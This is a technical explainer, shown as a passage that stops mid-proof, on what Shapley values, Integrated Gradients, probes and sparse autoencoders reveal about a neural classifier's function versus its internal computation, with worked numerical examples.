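# What Input Attributions and Dictionary Decompositions Establish About a Neural Classifier's Computation

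## A classifier as a function and as a computation

Input attributions and dictionary decompositions are two families of methods for explaining a neural classifier, a network trained on examples to sort images, sentences or rows of a table into a fixed set of classes. An input attribution scores each part of the input, such as each word of a sentence, by how much it contributed to one of the outputs. A dictionary decomposition rewrites the numbers inside the network as a sum of a few learned patterns, in the hope that each pattern stands for something a person can recognise. Shapley values are the best-known input attributions, and sparse autoencoders the best-known dictionary decompositions.

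A trained classifier is a function that assigns an output to each input, and it is also a computation, a sequence of steps that produces those outputs. Researchers apply input attributions and dictionary decompositions to the same models and call both results explanations. When the two seem to disagree, they often describe different things, so both may be right.

### Two classifiers in numbers

Hugging Face's tutorial *Behind the pipeline* works through a small classifier that labels English sentences as positive or negative. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the sentence "I hate this so much!" into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks), adds a marker at each end and replaces each of the eight resulting tokens with an integer. The network turns these integers into two raw scores, called logits, of 4.17 for "negative" and −3.35 for "positive". The softmax formula, $p_k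 = e^{f_k} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$, converts the logits $f_k$ into probabilities of 0.9995 and 0.0005. A milder sentence about waiting for a course gets logits of −1.56 for "negative" and 1.61 for "positive", which give "positive" a probability of 96 per cent.

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Adding 10 to both logits, for example, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Anyone explaining "the output" therefore has to say which number they mean.

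A classifier with $K$ classes is a function $f$ that takes an example $x$, made up of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and returns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. An input is one part of the example: a token, a pixel, an image patch or a table column.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, to images. The version documented in Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)* takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns 1,000 logits, one for each category in a version of the ImageNet photograph collection. What counts as one input is partly a choice. The image contains 150,528 colour values, but the network handles it as 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and most people would rather read 196 scores than 150,528.

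All of this describes the classifiers from outside. For the inside, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write a network as a chain of layers:

$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)}) \ \text{ for } l = 1, \dots, L,$$

where the last vector, $a^{(L)}$, is the output. The vector of numbers that the network computes at a layer for a given example is an activation.

In the Vision Transformer the chain begins when the network multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix, which gives one vector of 768 numbers per patch. It puts an extra learned vector, the class token, in front of the 196 patch vectors and adds to every vector a code for its position. Twelve layers follow, and each performs two operations on the whole set of vectors $z$:

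$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

MSA is self-attention, which lets each position use the vectors at all the others. MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each position separately. LN rescales the vectors before each of these operations, and MSA and MLP each add their output to the existing vectors. The classification head, a single linear layer, computes the logits from the final vector at the class token, without using the other 196. The sentiment classifier has a similar structure, with 768 numbers per token and a head that produces two logits.

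A classifier's function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that results from composing all its layers. It omits the intermediate results, so two networks can give the same output for every example but compute it by different steps. Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI models the scheme of the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the representations and processes that solve it, and both of these from their physical realisation. The match is loose because Marr's top level concerns the problem and its ideal solution, whereas a classifier's function includes every mistake the classifier makes.

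### Four questions about one prediction

People who want an explanation of a classifier may be asking any of the following:

1. Which inputs does the output depend on?
2. What would change the output?
3. What does the network represent inside?
4. Which steps produce the output?

We can ask what the logit of 4.17 for "negative" depends on, for instance whether it depends on "hate" alone or also on "so much". Asking what would change it is slightly different, because the answer may involve a word that isn't in the sentence, such as "don't" before "hate". An input can also affect the logit a good deal even if removing it doesn't change the label. Both questions are only about the function, so someone who knows nothing about the classifier's layers can answer them by submitting enough altered sentences and reading the logits.

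No amount of such querying settles what the network represents, which is a question about its activations, such as whether some layer contains a pattern that tracks hostility, emphasis, or the topic of the sentence. The question about steps is how the token "hate" comes to affect the logit, for example at which layer attention carries information from that token to the position that the head reads, and whether the network has combined it with "so much" by then. Both questions concern the computation.

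The question about steps always has one correct answer, which is a complete trace of the network's calculation on the example. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation", and it amounts to a formal proof that this example yields this output. But the trace is too long to be useful. For one picture in the Vision Transformer, the vectors that leave the twelve layers already contain about 1.8 million numbers (197 × 768 × 12). People want a summary in terms they can follow, and a summary, unlike the trace, can be wrong.

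Some papers divide these questions differently. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, groups input attribution with the study of internal mechanisms under "how" questions about the model, and keeps "why" for questions about a specific decision and how it might have differed. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the questions historically. They write that many attribution methods grew out of asking why a model made one particular decision, while mechanistic interpretability, the study of the steps inside networks, grew out of asking how a model solves a whole class of problems. Whether a question concerns one case or many is separate from whether it concerns the function or the computation. Input scores averaged over ten thousand pictures still describe only the function, while tracing a single picture through the network describes the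 computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, come closest to the division in the list above. In their survey, input attribution indicates which inputs matter for a prediction but leaves open how the model processes them.

### Intervening, and merely observing

To intervene on a quantity is to set it from outside, whatever would normally have determined it, and to let everything downstream run as usual. Intervening on an input means editing the example: one replaces "hate" with "love", or paints a grey square over part of a picture, and runs the whole network again. Intervening on an activation means running the network on the original example as far as some layer $l$, overwriting all or part of $a^{(l)}$ with other values $\tilde a$, and running only the remaining layers:

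$$f^{(L)}(\cdots f^{(l+1)}(\tilde a)\cdots).$$

The example itself stays as it was, and so do all the layers up to the edit.

Researchers choose the new values in several ways. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the common forms of ablation, which means removing a part to see how the output changes. Researchers can replace the part's output with zeros or with its mean over a dataset, or remove only its component along a single direction. If $d$ is a unit vector in that direction, this replaces $a$ with $a - (a \cdot d)\,d$. Activation patching instead copies the value from a run on another example. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model completing "the capital of France is". Patching in activations from the same prompt about Italy can shift the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome". Researchers can tell from this shift which activations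 carry the difference between the two prompts, but they learn nothing about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

Much work on internal representations involves no intervention. Researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some label from a layer's activations. If the probe does well, the label is decodable from that layer, but the network may not use the information. For example, suppose two numbers in a layer are always equal, and the head multiplies one by 3 and the other by 0. A probe on either number predicts the label equally well, but changing the number with weight 0 leaves every logit unchanged.

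Joshi and colleagues state the general rule using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above, and a probe yields only association. Experiments on real networks suggest that a model may or may not use the information a probe detects. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews a 2018 experiment that edited activations using a probe and concluded that probes can identify information the model uses. It also reviews the later "amnesic probing" of Elazar and colleagues, who trained probes for properties such as part of speech, projected out the directions the probes found, and measured the model's performance on its original task. High probe accuracy did not reliably go with a large drop in performance.

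Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, measured both decodability and influence in one image classifier. They trained a Vision Transformer to count one to ten black shapes in synthetic pictures until it made no errors. They then fitted probes for the count at each layer and copied activations between pictures with different counts (activation patching). In the final layers, the probes read the count from image patches that contained an object with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying activations at those positions did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate on such patches, but copying activations there did change the prediction. Copying the activation for one square from a two-object picture into a picture where that square stood alone changed the prediction from 1 to 2, although the square was present in both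 pictures.

Part of this follows from the architecture. The head reads only the class token, so nothing at the patch positions can reach the logits after the last layer. But in one of the four-object pictures, the effect had already disappeared by the tenth layer, with two rounds of attention left. The evidence comes from one small model and 20 pairs of pictures, which is weak support for a general theory of vision models but enough to refute the inference that readable information must be used.

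An intervention experiment can also measure an effect on something other than the model's output. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports an experiment that removed a sentiment direction from the activations of three language models. The experimenters then measured how accurately a separate classifier, which they had trained on activations from the same layer, told positive from negative sentences. Its accuracy fell, but it did not fall when they removed random directions of matched size. This is good evidence that the direction holds the sentiment information that such a classifier relies on. It does not establish whether the language models rely on the direction, and the paper claims only a direction in the representation.

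### What gets a score, and by what rule

Explanations that assign scores can differ independently in the units they score and in the rule that produces the scores. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) shows that researchers studying inputs and researchers studying network internals developed much the same rules, largely without reference to one another. (The paper also covers a third kind of unit, training examples.) The table gives one instance of each combination of unit and rule.

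| Scoring rule | Units are inputs | Units are internal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: how fast the output changes when the unit changes slightly | Sensitivity maps over pixels | Attribution patching |
| Removal of one unit: how far the output moves without it | Occlusion with grey squares | Ablation of a neuron |
| Shapley value: the unit's contribution, averaged over all orders of adding the units | SHAP | Neuron Shapley |

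Different rules can give the same units different scores. Suppose a logit is 1 if at least one of two words is present and 0 otherwise, and the sentence contains both. Removing either word alone leaves the logit at 1, so the removal rule scores both words at 0. The Shapley value averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. The first word added raises the logit by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word scores 0.5. The arithmetic would be the same if the two units were neurons.

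Comparing Shapley values with sparse autoencoders is therefore lopsided. The Shapley value is a rule for assigning contributions to units that someone must supply. A sparse autoencoder supplies units, but measuring how much each one contributes to a logit still requires choosing a rule. Barez and colleagues note that attribution methods begin to overlap with mechanistic ones when researchers apply them to internal representations, and that doubts about the methods' reliability still apply there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out that the readability of what a sparse autoencoder finds does not guarantee that it has any causal role.

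### The word "feature"

Both literatures call their units features but mean different things by the word. In work on input attribution, a feature is a part of the example; Zhang and colleagues mention pixels and tokens. In work on internals, it is something in the network. Joshi and colleagues define it as a subspace of a layer's representation, in the simplest case a single direction, while the Hugging Face tutorial uses "features" for the whole 768-number vectors. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) identify a further ambiguity within the work on internals: "feature" sometimes means a component of the model and sometimes the property that the component tracks, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Sharkey and colleagues avoid the ambiguity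 by using "latent" for the elements that a dictionary method learns.

It is clearer to use "input" for a part of the example and "dictionary feature" for a learned direction in activation space, together with a rule for how strongly it is active. A dictionary feature is a candidate vehicle for content. Anyone with the model and the dictionary can compute its direction and its strength on a given sentence. If a researcher names it "negative sentiment", that name is a hypothesis about its content, which can be false even when the direction and strength are computed correctly.

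## How Shapley values and other input attributions are calculated

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff that players earn together. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day. To explain a classifier, researchers treat the inputs as the players and one logit as the payoff.

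A company can open with half its staff, but most classifiers can't run on half a picture. Someone has to decide what the network receives in place of the absent inputs, and the value function $v$ expresses that decision. For each set $S$ of inputs, $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ count as present. The simplest value function takes the missing values from a single baseline $x'$, such as a black image:

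$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Here $f$ is the logit being explained, $x_S$ holds the example's values for the inputs in $S$, and $x'_{\bar S}$ holds the baseline's values for the other inputs.

### The Shapley formula and its axioms

With $N$ as the set of all $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

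The bracket is the change in output when input $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ if the inputs join one at a time in random order. The formula therefore gives the average contribution of $i$ over all $n!$ orders.

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(3, 1)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$. The value function is 0 for the empty set, 3 for $x_1$ alone, 1 for $x_2$ alone and 3 for both. If $x_1$ joins first, it adds 3 and $x_2$ then adds nothing. If $x_2$ joins first, it adds 1 and $x_1$ then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 2.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. The inputs split the first unit of output because either could supply it, and $x_1$ gets the other two because only it could supply them.

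Many people divide credit roughly as Shapley values do. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP method and software, Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people how three men should split their winnings. The men had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they won $5 because the prize equalled their highest score in dollars. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, and the most common answers were much closer to these than to the scores from rival methods. This is evidence about what people consider fair, but it doesn't establish whether someone explaining a classifier needs a fair division.

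Four axioms single out the Shapley formula:

- Completeness: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, which for a single baseline is the output minus the baseline output.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: an input that makes no difference to any set scores 0.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

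*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines why no other rule satisfies all four properties. Suppose a game has value 1 when every input in some group is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy property gives inputs outside the group a score of 0, and symmetry and completeness require the inputs in the group to share the 1 equally. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games once we subtract its value for the empty set, so additivity determines its scores. The max example is 3 times the game for $x_1$ alone, plus the game for $x_2$ alone, minus the game for the pair. The scores are therefore $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$ and $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, as before.

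Lundberg and Lee offered a shorter list of axioms and argued that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a counterexample. Adding the inputs in one fixed order and crediting each with the resulting change in $v$ satisfies the shorter list but gives different scores from the Shapley value. A more important limitation is that the uniqueness theorem takes $v$ as given, so two people can both use the Shapley value and get different scores because they fill in the absent inputs differently.

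### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient is an older score that takes less computation. For input $i$ it is the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$. For the max function at $(3, 1)$, the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, since a small change in $x_2$ does not change the maximum.

Gradients can miss large effects. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. But the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 and the only input gets an attribution of 0.

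Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the example and multiplies by the distance that each input travels:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

For the max function, the line runs through the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$. Everywhere after the start, $x_1$ is the larger number, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. The scores are $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $1 \times 0 = 0$.

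Integrated Gradients also satisfies completeness, because adding up a function's slope along a path recovers the total change. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total of the attributions within 5 per cent of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking the total each time.

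### Why two complete methods disagree

Completeness requires only that the two scores in the max example add up to 3, so $(2.5, 0.5)$, $(3, 0)$ and even $(0, 3)$ all satisfy it.

The methods take different routes from baseline to example. Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs together along the diagonal, where $x_2$ is never the larger number. The Shapley value switches inputs from baseline to example one at a time and averages over the two orders. The half point that $x_2$ receives comes entirely from the order that passes through $(0, 1)$, where $x_2$ is the larger number and determines the output.

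Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on smooth functions, which lack the sharp corner of the max function. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$, Sundararajan and Najmi get attributions of 180 for $x_1$ and 36 for $x_2$ from Integrated Gradients, but 170 and 46 from Shapley values. They also show that if we split each input's change from its baseline into many small steps and treat every step as a separate player, each input's total Shapley value approaches its Integrated Gradients attribution as the steps shrink, provided the function is smooth.

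Further axioms can separate the two methods, but they don't obviously favour either. When the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients gives scores in proportion to the inputs' values, which is why the ratio above is 5 to 1. Shapley values with a single baseline satisfy a different condition, that raising an input never lowers its score if the output never falls as that input rises. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, discussed a similar example using the minimum of two numbers and called the preference for one answer "somewhat subjective".

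The route also determines which altered examples the network processes. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients uses dimmed copies of the whole picture, while Shapley values use pictures with some patches intact and others black, which may look less like the training data.

### Filling in absent inputs

Changing the baseline can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey take $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. With baseline $(0, 0)$, each input scores one half. With baseline $(1, 0)$, the scores are 0 and 1, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, because they compare the input with different baselines.

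A baseline of zeros is often not neutral. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model in which a man's score for sex is 0 if the table codes men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes men as 1. For images, pixels that are already black get no credit under a black baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing each token's vector with zeros, though they admit that this is not a valid input to the network. The freedom to choose a baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that, for someone refused a loan, the baseline should match the applicant on features like age, so that only what the applicant can change gets a score.

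The alternative to a single baseline is to average over many plausible values. The marginal rule draws the absent inputs from the data without regard to the inputs that are present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

In practice, this means filling in the absent columns from other rows of the dataset and averaging the outputs. The resulting Shapley values equal the average of those computed using each row as a single baseline. A variant draws each absent input separately, which also breaks the relations among the absent inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated this variant the clearest, although it produces even more combinations that could never occur.

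The conditional rule draws the absent inputs only from cases that agree with the present ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

For example, if a person's weight is present and their body mass index is absent, the conditional rule fills in only body mass index values that are plausible for that weight.

The marginal and conditional rules agree when the inputs are independent. A small case from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how far apart they can be otherwise. Two inputs are always equal. The pairs $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ each have probability one half, and the model simply outputs $x_1$. At $(1, 1)$ the rules give these values:

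| Inputs present | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$** | **0.5 and 0** | **0.25 and 0.25** |

Under the marginal rule, fixing $x_2$ doesn't change the average output, because $x_1$ still varies freely, so $x_1$ scores 0.5 and $x_2$ scores 0. Under the conditional rule, fixing $x_2$ at 1 also fixes $x_1$ at 1, so either input alone determines the output. Whichever input is fixed first gets the full 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25. Both pairs of scores add up to 0.5, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 0.5.

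The marginal scores show which inputs the model uses, while the conditional scores show which inputs are informative about its output, given the patterns in the data.

The conditional result satisfies the dummy axiom, even though it gives $x_2$ credit and the model ignores $x_2$. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom concerns the value function $v$. The conditional value function changes when $x_2$ joins, so the axiom doesn't require $x_2$ to get zero credit. The corresponding statement about $f$, that an input the model ignores gets zero credit, is false here.

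### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they assumed that the inputs were independent and calculated marginal averages instead. Others tried to improve this approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal rule was already correct. In their view, a program's inputs cause its output regardless of what causes what in the outside world, so measuring an input's effect means setting that input and leaving the others alone, as the marginal rule does.

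*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticised both rules. Conditional scores depend on which inputs we list. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and the model outputs $A \times B$. When both are 1, each scores 3/8. If we also list an exact copy of $B$ as a third input, $A$'s score rises to 5/12, while $B$ and its copy get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. $A$ now looks more important than $B$, although the model's output hasn't changed.

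Kumar and colleagues object that the marginal rule makes the model process impossible examples. If one column of a table is the product of two others, the rule will produce mixtures of values that violate this relation, and the model learned nothing about such cases in training. They cite an experiment in which Slack and others exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on realistic examples but gave harmless outputs on the mixtures, so the scores hid the discrimination.

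In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied that each rule suits a different purpose. They recommended the marginal rule for a loan applicant who wants to know how to change a bank's decision. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub platform, ranked each applicant's columns by Shapley value under each rule, and set the top columns to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a logistic regression a column's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in log odds from setting that column to its average.

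In their second case, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores. This is better evidence because the researchers knew which genes mattered without relying on either rule, though it comes from one simulated outcome. The marginal scores did about as well when the researchers instead fitted a model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes. That took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

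The same paper shows that conditional scores are easy to misread. The researchers trained a model to predict mortality without using body mass index, but the index still received substantial conditional credit because it correlates with columns such as waist circumference. That credit may be useful to an auditor looking for hidden proxies, but it doesn't prove that the model uses body mass index.

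The marginal rule is better suited to reporting what a classifier itself depends on, but its scores depend on examples that may never occur. In the duplicated-input example, suppose we replace the model with one that outputs $x_2$. The two models agree on all the data, so the conditional scores stay at 0.25 each, but the marginal scores change to 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. They change only because the marginal rule uses the model's outputs on the impossible pairs $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$.

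Researchers still disagree about which rule is the default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used SHAP software apply the marginal rule unless the user chooses another. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional rule standard. Anyone reporting Shapley values therefore needs to say which rule they used.

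### Getting around the exponential cost

There are $2^n$ sets of $n$ inputs, and the Shapley formula gives each set a nonzero weight. If we can only query the model and know nothing about its form, an exact calculation has to test every set, because any untested one could change the answer. The sentence "I hate this so much!" has six tokens apart from the two end markers, which gives 64 sets. A table with 20 columns gives about a million, which is roughly where Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit. The 196 patches of a Vision Transformer give about $10^{59}$. The marginal rule multiplies the number of model evaluations by the number of rows used to fill in the absent inputs.

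The conditional rule poses a statistical problem as well as a computational one, because for each set we need the distribution of the absent inputs given the present ones, and the data rarely contain enough matching cases. In an example from Chen and colleagues' 2022 survey, conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet may leave only the person whose prediction we are explaining. Researchers therefore assume a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, or train a second model to fill in the absent inputs. The resulting error is hard to measure because the true distribution is known only in artificial examples.

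One general remedy is to sample orders at random and average the contributions. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a regression instead. It fits a simple additive formula to the value function by minimising

$$\sum_{S} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2.$$

The weights are infinite for the empty and the full set, so the fit must match those two exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that when the fit includes all the sets, the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values. In the max example, matching the empty and full sets requires $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 3$. Fitting the other two sets exactly would require $\phi_1 = 3$ and $\phi_2 = 1$, which add up to 1 more than the required total. Least squares splits the excess equally, giving $\phi_1 = 2.5$ and $\phi_2 = 0.5$.

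With many inputs, KernelSHAP fits the formula to a random sample of sets, so its scores are estimates that vary from run to run. Pairing each sampled set with its complement makes these estimates much more accurate. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved that this helps because Shapley values depend only on the differences $v(S) - v(N \setminus S)$, and pairing cancels everything else. In the max example, the difference is $3 - 1 = 2$ between the two single inputs and $3 - 0 = 3$ between the full and empty sets, so the Shapley values are again $(3 + 2)/2 = 2.5$ and $(3 - 2)/2 = 0.5$. *PolySHAP* (2026) also improves on KernelSHAP, by adding terms to the regression for interactions between inputs.

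Other methods are faster because they use the model's known structure. For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, the marginal Shapley value of input $i$ is exactly $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the input's average. The inputs don't interact, so each contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which they are added, and no sampling is needed.

Decision trees also allow an exact calculation. When we mix the inputs of one example and one baseline, the mixture reaches a given leaf only if certain inputs come from the example and certain others from the baseline. Each leaf is therefore a simple game whose Shapley values have a short formula. Because Shapley values are additive, we can sum them over leaves, trees and baselines. This algorithm, Interventional TreeSHAP, takes time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of baselines. A second version, path-dependent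 TreeSHAP, approximates the conditional rule using the share of training examples that went down each branch.

No comparable exact method exists for deep networks. DeepSHAP works backwards through the network and scores each component separately. It divides each score by the change in the component's input relative to the baseline, then multiplies these ratios along the paths from input to output. This takes little more computation than running the network once per baseline, but the result is generally not the Shapley value of the whole network.

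DeepSHAP can differ from the exact Shapley values even for a network of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline, a case in which Sarpong and Commey describe it as exact. The max function is a counterexample, since a network can compute it as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(3, 1)$, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so the ratio of their changes is 1. DeepSHAP then gives $x_1$ a score of 3 and $x_2$ a score of $1 - 1 = 0$. If a single component computed the maximum instead, DeepSHAP would use the exact Shapley values for that component and return 2.5 and 0.5. As Sundararajan and Najmi point out, DeepSHAP's scores depend on how the network arranges the calculation.

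The methods also differ in the access they require:

| Method | What it calculates | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling orders, KernelSHAP | Estimates of Shapley values under any of the three rules | Outputs only |
| Integrated Gradients | Its own score, by numerical integration | Gradients |
| Linear formula | Exact marginal Shapley values | Coefficients |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Exact single-baseline or marginal Shapley values | Splits and leaf values |
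| DeepSHAP | Approximate single-baseline or marginal Shapley values | Weights and activations of every layer |

Software normally computes gradients by working backwards through the layers, which requires the weights. Someone with access only to the outputs could still estimate the gradients by changing one input slightly at a time. Likewise, TreeSHAP uses a tree's internal structure only to save time. Querying the model on every mixture of inputs would give the same numbers, but more slowly.

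## Which questions input attributions can and cannot answer

When a Shapley value is calculated exactly and its value function is stated, it is one input's share of the difference between the model's output for an example and the baseline output. If a loan model gives an applicant a logit of 2.0 and averages 0.5 over the baseline, the scores for the columns of the application sum to 1.5. A score of 0.6 for income means that adding income to the columns already present raises the value function by 0.6, averaged over all orders in which the columns can be added.

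Short paraphrases easily overstate this. Sarpong and Commey say that marginal scores measure how the prediction would change if we forced an input to its baseline value. That change is the effect of removing one input from the full example, which can differ from the input's Shapley value. The two differ for the second number in the earlier example of the maximum of 3 and 1.

Three conclusions that people often draw from scores can be false even when every score is exact: that raising an input with a positive score would raise the output, that the model ignores an input whose score is zero, and that the inputs with the highest scores are the most relevant to the prediction.

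### Counterexamples with one input

When a model has only one input, completeness alone fixes that input's score at $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, so Shapley values under every rule agree with Integrated Gradients averaged over the same baseline.

The function $f(x) = \min(1, \max(0, 2x))$ is 0 for negative $x$, rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and stays there. If the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, half of that range gives an output of 0, a quarter gives outputs that average 0.5, and the last quarter gives 1, so the average baseline output is 0.375. At $x = 0.8$ the output is 1, so the score is $1 - 0.375 = 0.625$. Raising $x$ or lowering it slightly would not change the output. The score is positive only because the output is above the baseline average.

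For $f(x) = x$ at $x = 0$, with the same baseline, the output and its baseline average are both 0, so the score is 0. But the slope is 1, and any change in $x$ changes the output by the same amount.

The sign can also point the wrong way. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is the coefficient times the input's distance from its average. An applicant with less debt than average therefore gets a positive score for debt from a model that penalises debt, and would be wrong to conclude that borrowing more would help. (Under the conditional rule, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes, even this simple formula requires independent inputs.)

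Published work does rely on such inferences. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu and others took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule "had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure of relative risk.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that examples like these exist for every input of every example, under fairly weak conditions. They consider someone who wants to know how the output behaves when input $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. There are two candidate behaviours, such as rising and falling, and the person has to choose between them by looking at the scores. The theorem has four premises:

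- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline distribution.
- A rich model class: whatever the behaviour near the example, the class contains models that behave that way there and follow straight-line pieces of our choosing elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.
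- A baseline that reaches beyond the neighbourhood: it gives some probability to values of input $j$ more than $\delta$ away. When the baseline is the training data, a single training example out there is enough.

No rule that uses attribution scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has can beat guessing in the worst case. For any such rule, the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with one behaviour and the lowest among models with the other add up to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves.

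The proof builds two models that have opposite behaviour near the example but identical scores. Let $x = 0$ and $\delta = 0.2$, with the baseline uniform between −1 and 1 as before, and consider

$$f_+(x) = x - c\,\max(0, |x| - 0.2), \qquad f_-(x) = -x - c\,\max(0, |x| - 0.2).$$

Within 0.2 of the example, the last term vanishes, so $f_+$ rises and $f_-$ falls. Over the baseline, $x$ averages 0 and $\max(0, |x| - 0.2)$ averages 0.32, so $x$ has a score of $0.32c$ in both models. Setting $c = 3.125$ makes this score 1, and we can get any other score by changing $c$. If there are more inputs, we choose both models so that their outputs don't depend on them. Linearity and completeness then give the extra inputs a score of 0 and leave the score of $x$ unchanged, so every input has the same score in both models.

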